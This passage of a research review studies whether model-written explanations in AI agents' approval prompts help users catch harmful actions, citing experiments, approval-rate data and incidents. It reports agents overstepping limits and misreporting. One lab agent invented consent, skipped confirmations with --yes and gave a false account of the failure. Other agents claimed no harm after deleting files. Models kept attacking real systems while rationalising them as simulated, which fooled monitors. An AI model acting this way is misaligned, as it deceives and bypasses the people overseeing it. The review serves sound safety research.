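It is less clear how much the supervisors contributed to this. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator by itself, it avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. With a person supervising, the avoidance rate was at least 91% in each of those 11 tasks, but ranged from 25% to 82% in the other five. The failures were therefore concentrated in tasks where the agent would normally have relied on a person's judgement. Those tasks were presumably the hardest, and each rate rests on only about ten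 people, but they are the situations approval prompts are meant for.

When supervising, people also followed the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. One participant said of the products on offer, "I did not even see other ones." When asked whether they had noticed any manipulation, participants answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. They still avoided more manipulation when supervising, partly by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

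Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. This is the best argument in these studies for including the agent's reason in a prompt, since people guess at the reason when they aren't given it. But the stated reason also concerns the path the agent chose, so it could narrow their attention further.

### The experiment that is missing

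No published experiment appears to have varied whether the model-written risk explanation shown at the approval point is accurate, wrong or absent. Hossain and colleagues say that testing deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries is a necessary next step.

Some related work comes close to it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people whether an agent could have certain data, and included cases where the data was incorrect. However, it varied the request and attached a warning to be careful to every question. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared deceptive explanations with honest ones and found the deceptive ones more persuasive, but the explanations were about misinformation rather than agents' actions.

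Hossain and colleagues' materials would need only modest changes to test the effect of explanations. Every group could see the same requests, exact inputs and log, so that everyone had the means to check. One group would get no explanation, and the others would get an accurate one, a false one, or one that is true but leaves out the hazard. If people approved more harmful actions with the false explanation than with none, the false explanation would be making their decisions less safe. If the accurate explanation didn't lower the unsafe approval rate or raise the legitimate one, it would not be helping people decide.

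The incomplete explanation deserves as much attention as the false one. An omission is harder to catch because the reader has no false sentence to check against the log.

Varying what the explanation gets wrong would also help. The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. A false claim that an action can be undone may therefore do more damage than a false claim about which files a command reads.

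Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference like the one between the log and the consequence statement, each group would have to judge about 450 harmful requests. At six per person, that would take about 75 people, or more if each person's decisions were correlated. Hossain and colleagues had 20. If a realistic 3% of requests were harmful, each group would have to answer about 15,000 prompts. Only a company with a product in daily use could collect that many, probably by planting harmless test requests among the real ones.

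## Experiments on people reading explanations and requests in other settings

Phone apps' permission requests are the closest precedent for an AI agent explaining its own request, because in both cases the party that wants permission also gives the reason for granting it. Other experiments use quiz questions, news headlines and health advice, where people approve nothing but still have to decide whether to believe an explanation. Unlike the approval experiments, several of these include a group that saw no explanation or a group that saw a false one.

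### Reasons written by the party asking

When an iPhone app asks to use the camera or the user's location, the permission request includes a line in which the developer explains why. That line was optional when Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) studied it in *The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior*. In their online survey of 772 smartphone users, people were significantly more likely to approve requests that gave a reason. The researchers also examined 4,400 apps and found a reason in only about 19% of requests.

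More approvals are fine if the reasons given are true. But Liu, Leng and colleagues (2018) found in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Android Runtime-Permission Rationale Messages* that a significant proportion of the equivalent messages on Android misstated the purpose of the permission. Many others added no information to the phone's standard request.

Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people complied with requests more often when they heard a reason, even a trivial one. Someone asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. When the job was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. When the job was large, 24% agreed with or without the trivial reason, and 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. Each group had only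 about 15 to 25 people, so these rates are rough.

People seem to consider a reason more carefully when agreeing to a request has a downside for them. Approval prompts complicate this because users judge the size of the request from the same text that gives the reason. A command that wipes a database can look like a small request if the agent describes it as "Run the test suite".

### An early dispute about AI explanations

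In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Person and AI together did no better with explanations than without them, although many researchers had expected explanations to help people catch an AI's mistakes.

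Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people engage with an explanation when doing so is worth the effort. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and some of its explanations marked the route. The explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where following a marked route is much quicker than solving the maze. They helped less when they were difficult to read.

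These results are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on how much easier it makes checking the answer. Highlighting a phrase in a review doesn't make the reviewer's opinion easier to check, but a person can trace a marked route through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit. An approval prompt could contain either type of text. "I need to check that my change works" gives the user nothing to follow up. A line showing that `npm test` will first run `reset-db.js` gives the user something to check, at least if they can open the script.

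### Chatbot answers with explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of explanation that chatbots give by default. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering, participants saw the answer of a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants never learned which answers were right.

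| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most of a pilot group got wrong. Without links, the explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6, so accuracy rose slightly overall. But people rated the justification almost the same whether Theta was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also left fewer people wanting to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, the share fell from 65% to 28%.

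Links alone cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points, but adding an explanation undid most of that improvement. Putting a fluent summary above the evidence could have the same effect.

Checking a link took effort. Participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened one, compared with about one minute when they didn't, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. So even people who opened a source usually got these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The people who opened links may also have been more careful to begin with, so the links may account for only part of the 13-point difference.

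Some explanations included facts that contradicted the answer. Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent. They still agreed with 70% when it contained a contradiction like this one, which is very easy to check. However, the contradictions occurred by chance in only three of the 12 questions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

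Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and people accepted nine of those. The researchers then had participants repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation or for sources. In 44 of 47 attempts, people submitted the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. The Explain button that a Cursor user asked for could have a similar effect if it only produces more text.

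### Explanations of false answers

In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, 589 people rated how true headlines seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and people could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model that was already old when the study appeared.

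A false label by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation shifted belief by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions. The label therefore had the larger effect, and the explanation added a little over two fifths to it. If approval prompts work similarly, a wrong "LOW" label could mislead users even when the sentence beside it is harmless or missing.

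The researchers suggest that the false explanations may have been more persuasive than the honest ones because of their novelty and emotional content, as with fake news. Another possible reason is that most first ratings were already roughly correct, which would have left honest feedback less room to change them. The researchers had not preregistered the comparison between false and honest explanations, so the added effect of explanations over bare labels is the more reliable result.

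*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) measured trust in explanations from a newer model. The 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions, and each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation supporting it. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. After each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main basis for their rating: the explanation, their own knowledge, their general trust in AI or something else.

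Participants chose the explanation about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. These averages are close partly because of how the researchers divided the responses. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would often credit their own knowledge, which removed their low rating from this comparison. Across all questions, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, still a small gap on a seven-point scale.

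Every answer came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added. The researchers had also filtered out the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, so their results apply to well-made false explanations, which may be more convincing than an agent's average mistake. Participants rated their trust but did not have to act on it.

### What protected people

Knowing the subject helped participants in Fan and colleagues' study tell right answers from wrong ones. When they based their trust rating on their own knowledge, they gave right answers an average of 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. On easy questions, the averages were 4.98 and 3.69. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers about 0.2 points more than right ones.

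The subject of the question mattered in a similar way. In mathematics and logic, right answers scored 4.98 and wrong ones 3.95. In biology and medicine, wrong answers scored higher, at 5.10 against 4.76 for right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that people can spot a faulty step in an argument but tend to defer to what looks like an established fact. Claims about what a command does are mostly closer to statements of fact than to arguments, at least for a user who can't read the command.

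Older participants distinguished right from wrong answers better than younger ones, and participants with a bachelor's or master's degree did so better than those with less education. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers was 0.14 points among people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 among those aged 65 or over, though the oldest group was small.

Danry and colleagues gave participants a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether someone resists an intuitive but wrong answer. Higher scores made no significant difference to how people responded to false labels or false explanations. A false explanation raised belief in a false headline less when its argument didn't support its conclusion, but this flaw made no significant difference for true headlines.

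Danry and colleagues also found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a false explanation. This may not contradict the other study, in which knowledge helped. Participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel informed, and people can feel knowledgeable without recognising a specific error.

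The people who depend most on an explanation are probably the least able to notice what is wrong with it. In the `npm test` example, a developer who has used `reset-db.js` before may remember that `npm test` runs it, but someone new to the project will not. General experience with commands would help the newcomer only if it led them to open `package.json`.

### Learning from an assistant's record

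A user who can't judge a single explanation might still learn that an agent is unreliable. Experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that this requires feedback on the correct answers. In one experiment without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on the first four questions persuaded 89% of students on the fifth and last, compared with 90% for an assistant that had been right on all four.

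Students had felt especially unsure about the last question, which helps explain the very high rates. They estimated that the assistant that was wrong made errors more often than the one that was right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they still took its advice.

Feedback made students more sceptical, but only slowly. An assistant whose first four answers had all been shown to be wrong still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. Students also couldn't tell why it was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the assistant which answer to defend. A user who catches an agent in a false risk explanation may also have difficulty telling whether it was a mistake or deliberate.

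People's trust in the assistants started high and fell when they saw errors, though the researchers had expected it to build gradually. Users might therefore trust a newly installed agent's first approval prompts before they have any evidence about the agent.

Another of these experiments compared argument with bare assertion. The assistant contradicted the answer each student was most confident about, which was correct. A one-line message stating the wrong answer changed the minds of 17% of students, while a conversation changed the minds of 42%. This difference is larger than in most studies of written explanations, but here students could raise objections and the assistant could respond to them. A fixed sentence in an approval prompt can't respond, so the result is more relevant to products that let a user question the agent before deciding.

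### General warnings about AI

A product can warn users about AI in general instead of explaining a particular answer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with 500 adults in the United States in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. One group saw only the usual one-line disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example conversation about health. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

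The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a small to medium effect (d = −0.45, or a little under half a standard deviation). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models produce errors had no clear additional effect.

Lower trust did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only participants who already understood language models fairly well gained confidence from the cards. In written comments, many people concluded that they should verify important information, but few described what they would check or how.

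Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes but did not test whether people relied on good answers more often than bad ones. The disclaimer group had no comparable reading task, and people who have just read a stack of cards about AI failures may guess they are supposed to report less trust. The experiment does show that a warning can change how people feel about a system without giving them a way to judge its next answer.

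### When explanations made people more accurate

*LLM4Trust* by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reports a small experiment with a more favourable result. (This is not the Wang, Li and Tian team that surveyed agent systems.) Twenty volunteers used records of which members of an online community trusted each other to work out how much one member trusted another. Each of the 12 questions appeared twice, once with an explanation written by a language model and once without.

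Accuracy was 29% higher with the explanations, and confidence was 25% higher. In some other studies, explanations made people more confident without making them much more accurate. The volunteers here had basic mathematical knowledge but had never done this kind of task, so a written chain of reasoning probably taught them how to do it.

The researchers also removed the model's final answer from each explanation to encourage careful reading. Volunteers had to follow the steps to reach a conclusion, whereas Theta's readers saw its verdict first. Reviewers who read the consequence statement in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues also had to reach their own verdict. A developer could test whether withholding the verdict encourages careful reading by removing the risk level from a prompt and keeping the facts behind it.

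The experiment is too small to settle the matter, and its design may have exaggerated the benefit. Volunteers saw every question twice, so they could have reused what they had learned the first time, and Wang and colleagues don't describe how they controlled for that. The three models that wrote the explanations were right about two thirds of the time in a larger test on the same data, so some of the explanations may have pointed to a wrong answer. For approval prompts, the most important question is whether volunteers noticed such errors, but the paper doesn't report results separately for correct and incorrect explanations.

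### From quiz answers to pending actions

Explanations would probably affect approvals less than they affected quiz answers, because users already approve most requests. Suppose agreeing with Theta stood for approving an action, and 3% of actions were harmful. Over 1,000 requests, adding an explanation would produce about 107 more approvals of harmless actions and between one and two more of harmful ones. This would do more good than harm unless approving a harmful action did more than about 77 times as much harm as approving a harmless one did good.

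But people in the approval experiment accepted about 92% of harmless requests with only a short description, and the rate in daily use may be higher. If users already approved 99% of harmless actions, an explanation could add at most ten good approvals per 1,000 requests. The same small rise in harmful approvals would then outweigh the gain if approving a harmful action were about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The earlier theory examples assumed it was 19 times as bad. Explanations would then be worth adding mainly if they helped users refuse harmful actions, which Theta's explanations did not do.

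Approving an action also carries higher stakes than answering a quiz question, because the action may be irreversible. Higher stakes might make users more careful, as the large request did in the photocopier experiment, but only if users can see them.

Feedback on an approved action can also mislead. A user who approves `npm test` may see test results that look fine and conclude that the description was accurate.

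None of the quiz explanations came from a party seeking permission to act. Theta had nothing to gain from agreement, and the researchers had ordered any deliberately false explanations. A model that explains its own pending action is closer to the app developer, who writes the reason and benefits from the approval. The model may also have read files that the user hasn't, so it influences which facts the user hears about, whereas a quiz participant could follow a link to an outside source.

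A phone itself shows which permission an app is requesting, and almost everyone understands "camera" or "location" well enough to refuse if the developer's reason sounds odd. In an agent's approval prompt, the part that comes directly from the program is often a shell command, and a user who can't read it has only the agent's description to go on.

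## Evidence from deployed agents: approval rates, user reports and incidents

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Both figures come from real use, where people have their own files at stake, but neither shows whether people approve the right actions.

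Neither post explains how Anthropic measured the acceptance rate, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful. Newer models may propose fewer actions that users should refuse. A command also drops out of the count once a user picks "don't ask again". That should lower the acceptance rate, since people choose that option for commands they would have approved anyway.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan is a draft, and people also reject drafts for reasons unrelated to danger.

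### The same rate from careful and careless users

At an acceptance rate of 93%, users refuse 70 of every 1,000 requests. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 are harmful. Careful users might refuse all 10, along with 60 harmless requests they dislike for other reasons. Users who refuse 7% of requests at random would stop, on average, 0.7 of the 10 harmful ones.

| Users | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Acceptance rate | Unsafe approval rate |
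|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 60 | 93% | 0% |
| Indiscriminate | 0.7 | 69.3 | 93% | 93% |

When harmful requests are common, the acceptance rate limits how many of them users could have refused. If 20% of 1,000 requests were harmful and users refused 3% of all requests, they would have approved at least 170 of the 200 harmful ones. When harmful requests are rarer than refusals, users could have refused all, some or none of them at the same acceptance rate.

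Telling the two groups apart would take other data:

- what each approved action did, and what each refused one would have done
- answers to test prompts that the developer has planted and knows to be harmful or harmless
- the explanation beside each request, with a later check of its accuracy
- how long the user took, and whether they opened the command or a file
- the user's reason for refusing.

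The third item matters most for calibrated trust, because it would show whether users approve less often after false reassurance than after accurate reassurance.

Users' reasons for refusing matter because a log records every refusal the same way. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes wanted to reject a single action and sometimes the agent's whole approach. Their scrutiny also varied with time pressure and the importance of the task. The study therefore advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, which a product does when it turns them into a standing rule.

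### Fewer questions with experience

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often turn on full automatic approval, which means they answer no prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share was above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

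Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with monitoring. The data fit that account, but someone who has turned prompts off can object only by interrupting, so a higher interruption rate doesn't have to mean closer attention. An interruption can also come too late to prevent the action. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic had Claude sort these reasons, and none of the five most common ones specifically concerns danger.

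By June 2026, 62% of users had either run Claude Code in the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic also found that about half of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow some shell commands. Many of these rules allow every command that begins with `python` or `node`, which permits almost anything because such a command can run any program written in that language.

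### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic has published one study that used planted test prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, users in the earlier example would refuse an average of 1.4 of the 10 harmful requests, which is much closer to the result for the indiscriminate users than for the careful ones.

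The implied unsafe approval rate of 86% is well above the 55% that Hossain and colleagues found with their barest screen. Half of the requests in the Hossain experiment were harmful, while testers in Anthropic's study saw a single dangerous command among ordinary prompts, as a real user might. Those testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a decline, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who rushed would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may be because they made up more of the group that got that far.

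The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic doesn't say whether a description accompanied the dangerous command, so we can't tell from the study whether an explanation would have helped.

Evidence from real sessions is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the gap may come from differences in the users or their tasks. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default.

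### What browser warnings show about habituation

Web browsers provide much larger field records of whether people heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how users responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. A malware warning means that a site may infect the computer, and a phishing warning means that it may trick the visitor into giving up a password. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't verify a site's identity. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

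| Warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. This was surprising because earlier laboratory studies had found that people ignored browser warnings. Participants in one of those studies often said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have clicked through for the same reasons.

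The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, which made up about 72% of Chrome warnings in the study. It was often a false alarm, because a badly configured but harmless site also triggers it. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct.

The most common error in Chrome's SSL warnings was an untrusted issuer, meaning that the browser didn't recognise whoever had vouched for the site. It accounted for 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users clicked through 57%. People also clicked through untrusted-issuer warnings faster. About half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. But they didn't follow individual users over time, and they note that an expired certificate may be more surprising on a site that used to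 work.

Part of the gap between the browsers comes from how warnings were counted. Firefox could save a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who avoids one suspicious site and visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites when they had SSL errors, which removed those cases from its rate. All the data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics, and they may be less cautious than others.

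A later study, *Your Reputation Precedes You* by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that users clicked through only about a fifth of Chrome's malware warnings, and that browsing history affected whether they heeded one. Trust built up over months with an agent might have a similar effect. A study abstract on Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt* page reports that better warning design has raised the share of people who heed warnings.

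### Why better warnings worked, and what carries over

The successful warnings had advantages that an approval prompt usually lacks. They were nearly always right, so users seldom lost anything by heeding them. They filled the page and offered an easy way out. Leaving a suspicious website is a minor inconvenience, but refusing an agent's request may hold up the work. Most approval prompts concern harmless actions, so they resemble Chrome's SSL warning more than its malware warning.

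The placement of information also mattered. Chrome stated the specific SSL error in the main text, and click-through rates for the three most common errors varied by 24 percentage points. Firefox named the error only in a second dialog, which people reached after starting to bypass the warning, when most had probably made up their minds. Confirmation rates in that dialog differed by less than eight points between the main error types.

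Users pressed Chrome's "Help me understand" button at only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Claude Code's former explainer was also optional and appeared only when the user pressed Ctrl+E. At Chrome's rate, users would have opened it for 16 of every 1,000 prompts, but developers may be more curious about a command than web users are about a certificate.

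Habituation limits even a perfectly accurate explanation, because it can help only those who read it. Let s be the share of prompts that a user reads and c the chance that they refuse a harmful action after reading. If they approve everything they don't read, then:

unsafe approval rate = 1 − s × c

Suppose a user reads one prompt in ten and refuses half of the harmful actions they read about. They would approve 95% of harmful actions. If clearer explanations led them to refuse every harmful action they read about, they would still approve 90%. If they instead read half of the prompts, with no improvement in the explanations, they would approve 75%.

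The length of an explanation also matters, because a user who decides in 1.7 seconds can read only about seven words at an ordinary speed of about four words a second. That is enough time to read "Run the test suite", but probably not a useful warning about `reset-db.js` and the staging database.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) already cited "approval fatigue" as a reason to ask fewer questions. Akhawe and Felt likewise advise limiting the number of warnings. But fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions, which the product must first recognise.

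### What 290 public reports can show

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approval prompts. They left out cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated damage.

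User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. These categories overlap. The agent's mistakes or weak technical safeguards also contributed to many reports.

The 31 uninformative prompts are the closest match to the `npm test` example. One prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks like routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. In another report, Codex proposed a long shell script to change one word in a file outside the project, and offered to stop asking about the editing command it used. Zhong and colleagues blame prompts that show commands instead of effects. They don't separate prompts with a model-written explanation from those without one, so the 31 cases can't show whether explanations helped or hurt.

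The reports also can't show how often agents cause damage, because they include only problems that somebody noticed and wrote about publicly. About 70% come from GitHub, where programmers report faults. Users who refused a dangerous command have little to report, and users who carelessly approved one despite a clear warning may prefer not to publicise it.

For the same reason, the 80 cases don't prove that automatic approval is more dangerous than manual approval. They make up 28% of the reports, while roughly 20% to 40% of Claude Code sessions use full automatic approval, depending on the user's experience. The two figures cover different products and periods, but comparing them gives no clear sign that automatic approval is overrepresented among the reports.

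Agents' descriptions of the damage afterwards are more directly relevant to risk explanations. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time, and recognised the harm and apologised 21% of the time. In one report, an agent erased a file and then stated "No problems occurred". An agent that doesn't notice damage after causing it probably could not have warned the user about it beforehand.

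In the remaining 11%, the agent gave a false account, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a public report rarely contains enough evidence to tell a lie from a confident mistake.

### Approval that nobody gave

An agent can also be wrong about whether the user has agreed. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a university laboratory. The lab head and a second AI agent had discussed a software tool, and the lab head had decided against it. The second agent passed on an instruction to "stand down" to the main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the main agent acknowledged it.

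Six hours later, the lab head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem in the lab's systems. The lab head replied "continué", which in their usual mix of languages meant "keep talking". The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started installing it in the same turn.

The sentence looks like a request for confirmation, but the agent left no time for an answer. When the installer paused to ask for confirmation, the agent ran it again with `--yes`, which skips the question. This installed 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's existing skills. Within twelve minutes the agent had attempted a command with administrator rights, which the system blocked. Then the lab head noticed and told it to stop.

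The agent later gave two different accounts of the same events. Unprompted, it told the second agent that the process had failed because a required program was missing. In a structured interview, it described the events as a breach of its instructions. Someone who had read only the first account might have installed the missing program and let the agent continue. The second agent found and removed one package the next day but missed the 107 components, which a fuller review found days later.

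This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents invent consent. The lab had given the agent unrestricted shell access and conflicting instructions. The lead researcher had also built and operated the system, although the account rests mainly on logs. The case still shows why a product should take approval from a button or a typed confirmation tied to the exact action, rather than from a model's interpretation of a conversation.

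### Models that explained away the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Nobody was approving individual actions, but the incidents are still relevant to risk explanations because the models kept recording why they thought their actions were harmless.

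Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed them to be simulated. It withdrew that conclusion in September because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. For the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of cases.

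The model could therefore recognise the evidence but discounted it during the task. Khullar and colleagues found a similar contrast when models rated their own patches inside and outside the original conversation. Here, too, the model's earlier steps seemed to shape its judgement. A reminder to stay within the task made the model stop 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

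The model's stated belief about risk was a poor guide to what drove its actions, although Anthropic found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading. When researchers edited the record to make a target look more real, the model acknowledged much more often that it might be real, but went ahead at about the same rate. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real made it abandon its original route. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that they were private, compared with 13% otherwise.

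Two other models provide better examples of sincere error. One tested whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. But when researchers reran the episode, it usually continued the attack. The other, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

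Any of these models could have given a confident but wrong answer to a user who asked about risk, and another model that reads the same reasoning can be misled too. Monitors that Anthropic tested on a model's private reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the reasoning that the targets were simulated. The classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode, which don't read the agent's account, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth.

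## Tests of other ways to write and check the explanation

A model can misjudge the action it proposes, and an agent under an attacker's control can misdescribe its action in the approval prompt. Developers can rely less on that model by having a separate model write the explanation, generating it with program code, or linking its claims to evidence. They still have to test whether the explanation is correct, whichever method they use.

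### A separate explainer with only the request and the action

The smallest change is to have a separate model call write the explanation from only the user's request and the pending action. The explainer then doesn't read the acting model's argument for the action. This also avoids the setting where self-attribution bias arises, because the command doesn't appear as the explainer's own earlier output.

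The closest evidence comes from automated reviewers, which decide whether to allow actions in the user's place. Anthropic reports that its reviewer judged overeager actions (ones that go beyond what the user would approve) better when it did not read the agent's own prose or its tools' output. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a reviewer kept separate from the agent because an agent optimised to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Both reviewers produce verdicts, so neither report shows that a separate model writes better explanations for people.

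Two incidents from Anthropic's internal log show what such an explainer could and couldn't contribute. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. An explainer that saw only the request and the command could write, "This deletes branches on the shared server, which you did not mention." In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The same explainer could point out that the user never named a job, but it couldn't tell whose job the agent had picked.

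For `npm test`, such an explainer would probably write "Runs the test suite" as well, because it would have seen neither `package.json` nor `reset-db.js`.

### Text generated from the action

Banks and makers of hardware wallets (devices that guard the keys to cryptocurrency) have long dealt with the risk that a computer displays one payment and sends another. Their solution is a trusted screen that gets the payment details directly, without passing through software that an attacker could alter. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies the same principle to agents under the name "consent integrity". The user must see what will actually run, which requires four things:

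1. A program outside the agent writes the description from the action itself.
2. The description covers every fact relevant to security, such as where data goes, what the action permanently destroys, and whether it runs code from the internet.
3. The user reads and answers the prompt through a channel that the agent can't alter or answer.
4. The approval is valid only for that exact action.

The second condition is much harder to meet for agents than for payments. An amount and a recipient mean something to the person paying, while the effects of a shell command may depend on scripts, settings and other machines. No program can work out the effects of every command. Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee, in which the program reports each fact it can extract and marks as uninspectable anything it can't classify. The prompt may state that an action can't be fully explained, but it must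 not make an unclassified action look safe.

To meet the fourth condition, the program would have to compare the scripts that the command runs as well as the command itself. If it compares only the words `npm test`, an approval remains valid after someone edits `reset-db.js`.

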